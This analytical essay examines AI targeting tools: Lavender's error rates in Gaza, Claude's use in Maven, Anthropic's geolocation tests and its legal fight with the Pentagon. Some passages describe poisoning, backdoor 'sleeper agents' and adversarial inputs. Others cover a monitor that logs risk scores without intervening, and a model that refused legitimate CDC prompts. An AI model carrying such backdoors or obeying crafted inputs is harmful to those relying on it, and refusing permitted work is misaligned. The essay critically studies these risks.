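The technology seems to have begun as an aid to investigators. In 2023 a colonel who ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that used a list of people already incriminated to find "dangerous people". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reported his claim that the system did in seconds what had taken hundreds of investigators weeks. The unit had used its AI in 2021 to identify commanders of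 Hamas missile units. Human Rights Watch believes the system he described was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain the method, called positive-unlabelled learning. The developers give the software data on a small number of confirmed militants and on a large population whose status they don't know. The software finds features that the militants share, then rates everyone else from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble the militants. According to a book by the commander of Unit 8200, useful features for such a machine include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently.

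A rating of 80 means that a person closely resembles the people on the list, not necessarily that they have an 80 percent chance of being a militant. Nobody has published a check of the ratings' calibration. The war also made some features less informative, because bombing and evacuation orders forced civilians to move house and many lost or swapped their phones.

Before October 2023, Abraham reports, the army used the term "human target" for senior operatives whom it could kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer had to gather evidence of each person's rank, find their address and work out when they were home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far too many for the old procedure.

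About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, which until then had been an auxiliary aid. At its peak the system flagged some 37,000 people. Officers now chose bombing targets using ratings that investigators had used to decide whom to look into next. The tool also now had to find junior operatives. One senior officer said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war, so the list of known militants probably contained few of them.

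### What the 90 percent measured

Lavender could be no better than the loose definition of a militant in its training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. A model trained to treat rescue workers' calls as those of militants will give high ratings to other people who communicate like rescue workers, and those ratings will be correct by the model's own labels. Only one source described the training data, but other officers said that the system did flag police and civil defence workers.

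The army based its approval of Lavender on one test, in which intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the tool had flagged. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. Because they checked only flagged people, this figure measures the tool's precision but does not measure its recall.

"Affiliation with Hamas" is also broader than membership of its military wing, because Hamas ran Gaza's ministries and police. Abraham writes that 10 percent of the people on the list were not in the military wing, but that follows only if the checkers counted nobody but fighters as affiliated. If they also counted ministry staff, more than 10 percent were not fighters. The accounts also don't describe what evidence the checkers used. If they mostly reread the phone records that had produced the rating, they would have tended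 to repeat its mistakes.

The number of people wrongly flagged is uncertain, though critics often put it at 3,700 by multiplying 10 percent by 37,000. Even if the sample of 300 people was representative, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. But the sample may well not have represented the full list, because the threshold kept changing. The senior officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that the size of the list depended on "where you set the bar".

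A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate among them is likely to be higher. In an invented example, a strict threshold flags 15,000 people, 90 percent of them correctly, and a looser one adds 22,000, 60 percent of them correctly. Precision for the whole list falls to 72 percent, and about 10,300 people are on it by mistake. The 90 percent result from testing the strict threshold does not apply to this longer list.

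An army that sets its threshold by weighing the harm of missing a militant against the harm of killing someone by mistake could have a reason to lower that threshold. After 7 October, many Israeli officers may sincerely have thought that leaving a militant alive had become far more dangerous. But a day without targets changes neither harm, so it gives no reason to lower the threshold.

A check of somebody's affiliation also leaves several later errors untested. The same officer said that most mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who was then the one the army bombed. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, followed the phones of flagged people and alerted officers when they came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool with this function, and considers phone location too inaccurate to establish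 that a given person is in a given place. If Lavender is right about a man 90 percent of the time, the phone is with him 90 percent of the time and he is still at home when the bomb lands 90 percent of the time, the strike reaches a correctly identified man only 73 percent of the time. (The second and third figures are invented, and the sum treats the errors as independent.)

That officer also supplied the investigation's best-known detail, saying that he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person. He said he checked only that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman using her husband's phone, but any man whom Lavender had wrongly flagged would pass it.

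The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reported longer reviews of recommendations, lasting from three minutes to five hours. Two of those interviewed said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked without any corroboration. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week, so it would be wrong to treat 20 seconds as the standard review for all 37,000 people.

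### Civilians in the building

Even correctly identifying the target would not have shown who else was there. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative in the first weeks. The senior officer said the limit later dropped to five, which made attacks difficult when families were home, and then rose again. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save the expensive guided ones, and these unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

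One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the identification is right 90 percent of the time, a strike that kills everyone in the house kills an average of 10.1 civilians. If it is right every time, the average is 10. Better identification hardly reduces civilian deaths in such a strike, because nearly all of them result from the decision to bomb the house with the civilians inside.

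The army also used software to estimate how many civilians were present. A soldier told the Washington Post about a plan to bomb around 50 buildings in northern Gaza. To estimate occupancy, his unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method didn't account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children without phones. If half the people in a district have phones and half of those phones are dead, the formula gives 25 percent even when everyone is at home. The result is also an average for the whole district, so it can't show which buildings are empty.

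The Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, involves both finding objects and choosing targets. One of its algorithms searched satellite images for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets, and a former officer said such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst can check the image for the fabric. But Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, also lists among the Gospel's outputs the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population. Correctly identifying one of these buildings does not establish that the army may attack it.

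Former officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Commanders could therefore read an algorithm's finding without knowing where it came from, and have no reason to ask about the algorithm's error rate.

### The Israeli military's account

The IDF rejects much of this. In an account it updated in October 2026, it says Lavender is a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives. It says an analyst must independently establish that a person is a lawful target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the finding, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says its rules require an individual assessment of civilian harm for each strike, which contradicts the testimony about fixed limits.

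| Claim | Who or what supports it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated people by their likeness to known militants | The colonel's 2023 lecture and slides, and several officers | Lavender is a database that cross-references sources |
| It flagged some 37,000 people | Four officers | There was no such kill list |
| A sample was 90 percent correct | Officers, with no published test | No figure given |
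| Review took 20 seconds | One officer | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| One piece of corroboration replaced two | Two people who spoke to the Washington Post | No tool can be the sole basis for a target |
| The threshold fell when targets ran short | One senior officer | Every target must meet the legal definition |

The documents are strongest on how the technology works. In his lecture the colonel said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." That sounds like more than a plain database, although a database can also store ratings from another program. He also said people make the final decisions. The lecture took place before the war, so it isn't evidence of how officers used the ratings afterwards.

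The public evidence about practice during the war consists of testimony from six officers and written rules. Both could be accurate, because a tired officer with dozens of names to clear may not have carried out the independent review that the rules require. The officers had direct experience and described their own conduct in unflattering terms, which makes them more credible, but six people can't establish how common a practice was. The Washington Post's interviews support the claims about weaker corroboration, though some of its anonymous sources may be the same people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

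### Whether the tools protect civilians

The IDF told the Washington Post that, if anything, its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. This could be true, since an analyst who can see all the intelligence about a building in one place may notice that a family has moved in. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. Abraham's senior officer, who had lost people on 7 October, trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument, since grief and anger do affect judgement, but people still had to set the method's threshold and the limit on civilian deaths.

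The public evidence for these benefits is thin. The IDF has not published error rates with and without the tools. An internal audit described to the Washington Post found that one language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer, and that some Arabic software misunderstood important slang. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, said it greatly increased pace but doubted that it did as much for quality. RUSI accepts that AI could refine targeting but finds that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

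Greater accuracy can also coincide with more deaths if the number of strikes rises. If a tool cuts the average civilian deaths per strike from two to one, but the army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, the total rises from 200 to 300. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that this happened in Gaza. By the Israeli army's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, so the daily rate was at least about three times as high.

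Ben Daniel also recounts an exchange, published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, from about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Ben Daniel takes this as evidence that AI enabled destruction that the old procedures could not have sustained. But the exchange also supports the possibility that without the tools the army would have bombed with even less regard for what it was hitting. The number of targets can't establish whether the software increased the deaths, because that depends on what the army would have done without it.

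The overall death toll can't show how much Lavender contributed to the killing either. Gaza's Health Ministry, which doesn't separate civilians from fighters, had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. During the war, the Israeli army also widened its definition of a human target, accepted more civilian deaths per strike and dropped unguided bombs on family homes. Any of these changes could have led to many deaths with or without Lavender, although the officers' accounts suggest that the army would have struggled to apply the wider definition on that scale without it.

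Figures from the war with Iran are also hard to interpret. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, with AI tools helping to generate and rank them. They cite a count by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran over the first 40 days. These figures can't give a death rate for AI-assisted strikes, because Israel was bombing Iran too and the Airwars count isn't limited to attacks that used AI. Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that such systems reduce civilian casualties poor and contested. To get better evidence, investigators would have to compare strikes made with and without the tools, on similar targets, with similar weapons and under the same limit on civilian deaths.

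## General-purpose models and the limits on their use

A truck detector only detects trucks, so its developers can list the conditions that matter and test it in each one. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text or image, and the user sets the task by typing a request. An analyst can use the same model to translate an intercept, summarise patrol reports and rank possible targets, and the likely errors differ for each task.

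Testers can still establish an operating envelope for such a model, but only one task at a time. A unit with 20 tasks, five languages and four kinds of source has 400 combinations to cover. Testing each with 100 graded examples takes 40,000 examples, and a good score on one combination may be weak evidence of how the model will perform on another. Kane and Chaudhry write that reliability varies enormously by task and that developers update these models every few months. They conclude that the Pentagon can no longer test a system once and use it indefinitely.

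Input shift can also make a model perform worse even if the model itself hasn't changed. Once an enemy changes its code words, a test on last year's intercepts no longer measures how well the model handles current ones.

### Claude inside Maven

Targeting staff got access to Claude, a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic, through software they already had. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, treats both facts as undisputed.

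One of those platforms was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the military used Claude in Maven to speed up target analysis, produce other kinds of intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Neither account separates Claude's work from that of Maven's detectors and databases, so it's unclear how much of the target list depended on the language model.

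To people who already use the platform, a new model may look like just another feature. The licences, training and security approval are already in place, but they are not evidence that the model can do a particular job. Combining tools can also hide uncertainty. If a detector reports a possible missile launcher with a score of 0.6 and the model's summary mentions "a launcher", a commander who reads only the summary won't know that the detection was uncertain.

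The Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, according to the court order. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. These tests can cover only the uses that somebody anticipated.

### Anthropic's tests of intelligence work

Some of the most detailed public measurements of these models on intelligence tasks come from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). The company tested its own models and several Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. It had reasons to find the models capable, because it sells some of them and used the results to argue for safeguards against misuse.

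One evaluation tested whether models could work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, and then sort those people into categories of interest. The researchers used a model to write posts across four platforms for two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. They used these posts to create 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and graded the models' answers by F1 score. Claude Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks but did worse than they did on hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and the people of interest were more careful.

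A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. This saves a lot of time if the links are right, but an analyst who has to check them must go back to the posts. The invented posts were also repetitive and somewhat unnatural, and Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not as a measure of how well they would do on real accounts.

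The other two evaluations used real data. In one, the models had to locate 6,000 geotagged Flickr photographs without seeing the tags or using search tools. In the other, they had to find where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of each person's posts, taken from a public collection made in 2010, but they could use a restricted search tool.

| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: within 1 km | Text: median error |
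|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

Anthropic compared the models with human players using published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate Street View scenes. The top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 km. The two Mythos models did much better, though on different pictures. The players could look around and move through the scene, which the models could not, but Street View images are all taken from streets, while the Flickr photographs given to the models are far more varied. Anthropic describes the best models as "approaching superhuman" on outdoor photographs, which seems fair for this kind of puzzle.

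The median also doesn't show how often a model gets close to the true location, which matters for targeting. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photographs within a kilometre. Even the best model was more than a kilometre off on three photographs in four. An investigator can use an estimate that is 37 km off to decide which city to search, but not to choose a building.

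In the text test, at least one of six models reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8 percent, within a kilometre of home. Most of these people had named a dormitory, a venue or a street. Seventeen had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, local events and sports teams. The researchers attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck, because the model had guessed the centre of the right metropolitan area and the user happened to live nearby. "At least one of six" is also a generous standard, since an analyst with six different answers would not know which to believe.

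According to Anthropic, these evaluations resemble searching large cities for people whom someone wants to surveil further, and do not closely represent finding an exact position in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield. The company leaves that task to future research. The results are good evidence that general-purpose models can help an investigator narrow a search, but they do not support using the same models to produce coordinates for a strike.

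### Invented answers

An analyst can check a detector's report against the image, but a language model may produce false statements in the same confident prose as the rest of its output. The Brennan Center warns that such models can make false analysis sound persuasive, which makes commanders more likely to accept it under the pressure of war.

There is little direct public evidence of how often models fabricate information in intelligence work. Kane and Chaudhry cite a general benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models fabricated answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. These figures show how widely models differ, but they are a poor estimate of how often a current model would fabricate information when summarising intercepts. The benchmark dates from 2025, and answering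 from memory is harder than summarising a supplied document.

Anthropic's evaluations give some evidence from closer to intelligence work. To check whether models had memorised the Twitter collection, the researchers asked them where 185 users lived, identifying each user only by a meaningless pseudonym. This gave the models no basis for an answer, and a careful analyst would have said so. The models' median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km they would have got by always guessing New York. Because the researchers had asked for a location, though, the test doesn't cleanly measure how readily the models guess.

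Other errors are harder to catch because the reasoning behind them was plausible, and a reviewer who read only that reasoning might well have approved it. Given a photograph of a Stag's Head pub in Cape Town, Sonnet 5 chose Wellington because a better-known pub of that name is in New Zealand. In another case, two Mythos models took a surname from a user's memorial post about a grandmother and searched for it in family records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family, but their estimates were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

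Small error rates also add up in long documents. Suppose a model writes a summary with 40 factual statements, and each has a 2 percent chance of being invented. If the errors are independent, about 55 percent of such summaries (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) would contain at least one invented statement. An office could catch many of these by requiring a link from each statement to its source, but someone would have to check the links.

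### Personal data and new points of attack

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that commercial models bring their own dangers to military intelligence, however accurate they are. They thought policymakers had focused on whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon and had neglected surveillance and targeting, where armed forces were already using AI.

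Companies train commercial models on text and images that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers, and this material often includes details about private people. Khlaaf and colleagues think the models therefore link commercial data to target lists. They also argue that nobody can reliably remove the personal data, because attackers can recover pieces of it from a model's answers, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone can expose that person further. They acknowledge that Lavender was not a general-purpose model, but treat it as a precedent for targeting people by their data.

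Later evidence supports Khlaaf and colleagues' worry about surveillance better than their view that the risk comes from personal data in training sets. None of the models that Anthropic tested could locate a user from a pseudonym alone. The models inferred where people lived from searches and from posts that the researchers supplied, rather than from memory. The check was narrow, since a model that doesn't recognise a pseudonym might still remember somebody by name. But it suggests that a model trained without personal data could do much the same work if an agency supplied the data. Khlaaf and colleagues also recommend limits on what agencies may buy and feed into a model, which would address this problem more directly than cleaner training data.

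They also warned that commercial models would spread these abilities to adversaries, and that warning has held up well. On the text test, the downloadable Kimi K3 was only about 6 km behind the best model, and its supplier cannot withdraw copies that people have already made.

The rest of Khlaaf and colleagues' argument is about security. An attacker can craft an input that makes a model give a wrong answer or ignore its restrictions. Someone can plant false material on websites that developers will later use for training, or hide a "sleeper agent", a behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. The people who label data and grade answers could do similar damage. Military engineers normally expect to trace every component of a critical system to its origin, which is hardly possible for a model trained on a large part of the web. They therefore suggest separating military models from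 commercial ones, though they admit that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data.

The evidence comes from research demonstrations, not from attacks on a model in military service. But in March 2026 the Pentagon made a similar argument about Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and described Claude as a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so if the argument is sound, it applies to every supplier of such models. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

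Anthropic showed in court, without contradiction, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the model is running on a military system. This largely answers the fear that a supplier might tamper with a model during a war, but it doesn't address poisoned training data, which would have affected the model before delivery. Tests before deployment would reveal a sleeper agent only if they included its trigger.

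American policy has gone against the paper's main recommendation. Claude Gov is a separate set of models, but a commercial company makes them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and permits them to build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also tells them to share the adapted or custom-built tools across national security agencies "to support multiple missions where possible", which means reusing them. However, it requires testing and says agencies should choose technology optimised for its intended use.

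### Terms, safeguards and rules

A general-purpose model can attempt almost any task, so somebody has to decide what it may be used for. A supplier can do this in its terms of use. Anthropic's policy lists "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Its version for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic can't enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. A breach would therefore become known only if somebody reported it.

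Developers can also build limits into the product by training a model to refuse certain requests or by adding software that detects and blocks them. The commercial version of Claude has both. Claude Gov has some of the training but only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores.

Such safeguards can hinder legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Safeguards can also be too weak. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that no leading model had sufficient safeguards to prevent its use in autonomous warfare, although the company did not test targeting accuracy or real US military workflows.

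Government rules could fill the gaps, but they have been easy to waive or replace. A 2024 national security memorandum required safeguards such as testing for privacy risks. The Brennan Center notes that agencies could waive these safeguards if they created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The June 2026 memorandum replaced the 2024 memorandum and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems.

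### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

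Anthropic's case for limiting the use of its models rests partly on the conditions in which they work reliably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He said the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI can now do with data about Americans. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

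The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon's position. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stresses the "operational uncertainty" when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because a commander can't plan around a tool whose supplier might object during an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Kane and Chaudhry, who are critical of the Pentagon, also see problems in leaving such decisions to companies.

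A lawful use of a model can still be unreliable. It may be lawful to have a model translate a dialect it handles poorly, and a clause permitting all lawful uses doesn't warn the analyst that the translation may be wrong. Anthropic was better placed to know how its model fails, and the Pentagon to know how it would use the model. Neither has published test results for the uses in dispute.

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused a final demand, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic sued in two courts, under two different laws.

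On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and the judge found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. As evidence, she noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

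On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the other way, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law in this case defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese news report by 杨, explains that the majority did not dispute the California finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that this law does not require one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

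On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Neither case is about whether Claude is accurate enough for any military task.

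A complete victory for Anthropic would also leave most intelligence uses unaffected. Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, points out that the company's two limits would not have stopped the use of Claude to recommend targets in Iran, because people formally approved the strikes. She accuses both sides of ignoring the law of war, which binds them whatever their contract permits, and argues that neither should decide what counts as safe and lawful. The public record can't settle her allegation that American officers approved strikes without meaningful review. But she is right that the dispute concerns fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not the use of a general-purpose model to rank foreign targets.

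### The June 2026 memorandum

While the lawsuits continued, President Trump issued a memorandum on 5 June, NSPM-11, that changed the rules for all suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which the armed forces depend. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

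The text does not mention terms of use. A company whose only limit is a contract term it can neither monitor nor enforce arguably cannot block anything. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the clause as ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and Kane and Chaudhry interpret it similarly. Suppliers will probably be cautious and interpret it that way too.

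Part of this policy is reasonable, since an army shouldn't depend on software that someone else can switch off in a war. But when applied to terms of use, the policy also discourages suppliers from stating where their models don't work. A company that writes "not suitable for locating people for strikes" into its contract may be describing its test results, but an agency could treat the sentence as a restriction. Kane and Chaudhry warn that the Pentagon now has an incentive to prefer suppliers that impose fewer limits, at a time when it can't independently check what any of them deliver. Agencies could reduce this problem by asking suppliers for a list of tested and untested uses that has no contractual force. Commanders would then read the warnings but could still overrule them.

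## Human review and old data at high speed

A person usually has to approve these tools' output before anyone acts on it, but this protects people only if the reviewer can find the mistakes. An analyst who has an hour for each proposed target can look for a recent satellite image, read the original intercept and ask a colleague who knows the area. If there are only a few minutes, the analyst will probably just reread the summary on the screen, which may catch a typing error but not a record that is years out of date.

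Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, she cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. The 20-second reviews that an Israeli officer described for Lavender are an extreme example.

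### Time per target in the war with Iran

Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace of the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about 1,000 targets, was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The average pace over the first 38 days was lower, with 13,000 strikes in total, but they also cite a claim by Project Maven that it has since reached 5,000 targets in one day.

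A rate of 1,000 targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. If ten teams work round the clock and share the targets equally, each team has about 14 minutes per target.

| Pace | Targets or strikes per day | One every | Time for each, with ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 38-day average | 342 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Maven's claimed maximum | 5,000 | 17 seconds | under 3 minutes |

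These review times are calculated from an invented number of teams, not measured. Planners may also have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. Some strikes may have hit the same target again, which would mean fewer separate decisions. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that about 500 targets a day left just under three minutes for each, but that assumes a single team handled all the targets one after another.

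Still, checking each target carefully would take many staff. American doctrine, as Kane and Chaudhry summarise it, requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. A team that did all three in 14 minutes would average less than five minutes on each. If a proper review takes an hour, ten teams can complete 240 a day, and 1,000 a day would need 42 teams. A commander with only ten teams would have to let a queue grow or shorten the reviews.

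Shorter reviews can let through many more mistakes even if the tool works as well as before. Suppose that 5 percent of proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of those errors when they spend an hour on each target but only 40 percent when they spend 14 minutes (these rates are also invented). At 240 targets a day, 12 are wrong and an average of 1.2 get past the reviewers. At 1,000 a day, 50 are wrong and 30 get past them. The unit approves 25 times as many wrong targets while considering only about four times as many targets overall.

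The share of the tool's proposals that are wrong may also rise as a campaign goes on, because once the obvious targets are gone, real ones make up a smaller share of what remains. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

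### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias takes two forms. People overlook things that the machine hasn't reported, and they follow its wrong advice even when they can see better evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both among student volunteers using a simple flight simulator. Some students had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

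Skipping checks can be reasonable. If a tool's last 200 reports were correct, an analyst who skips the next check will almost certainly do no harm and will save time for other work. But people learn how much to trust a tool from its old use. If the tool is then moved to a front where it is wrong four times as often, its users may keep checking at the old rate until something goes badly wrong.

Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong advice from AI, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82 to 46 percent. In *Bending the Automation Bias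 Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much. Those who knew least were slightly averse to it, and those who knew most were more balanced. The participants were members of the public rather than soldiers, but the result suggests that a brief introduction to a tool may increase confidence before it improves judgement.

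People can also trust a tool too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, presumably because they could tell when to overrule it.

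One of the best examples, again from breast screening, is the Swedish MASAI trial, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025. Software rated the risk of each scan. Most scans then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, while the riskiest still went to two. Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the group screened with AI, against 262 in a control group of about the same size. With AI, they had 44 percent fewer readings to do, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

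A targeting cell could divide its time in a similar way. Ten teams together have 14,400 minutes a day. If they spend five minutes on each of 800 straightforward targets, such as missile launchers in open desert, they have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. But this works only if the cell can tell which targets are straightforward. If it sorts them by their database entries, a school wrongly listed as a military site may get the five-minute review.

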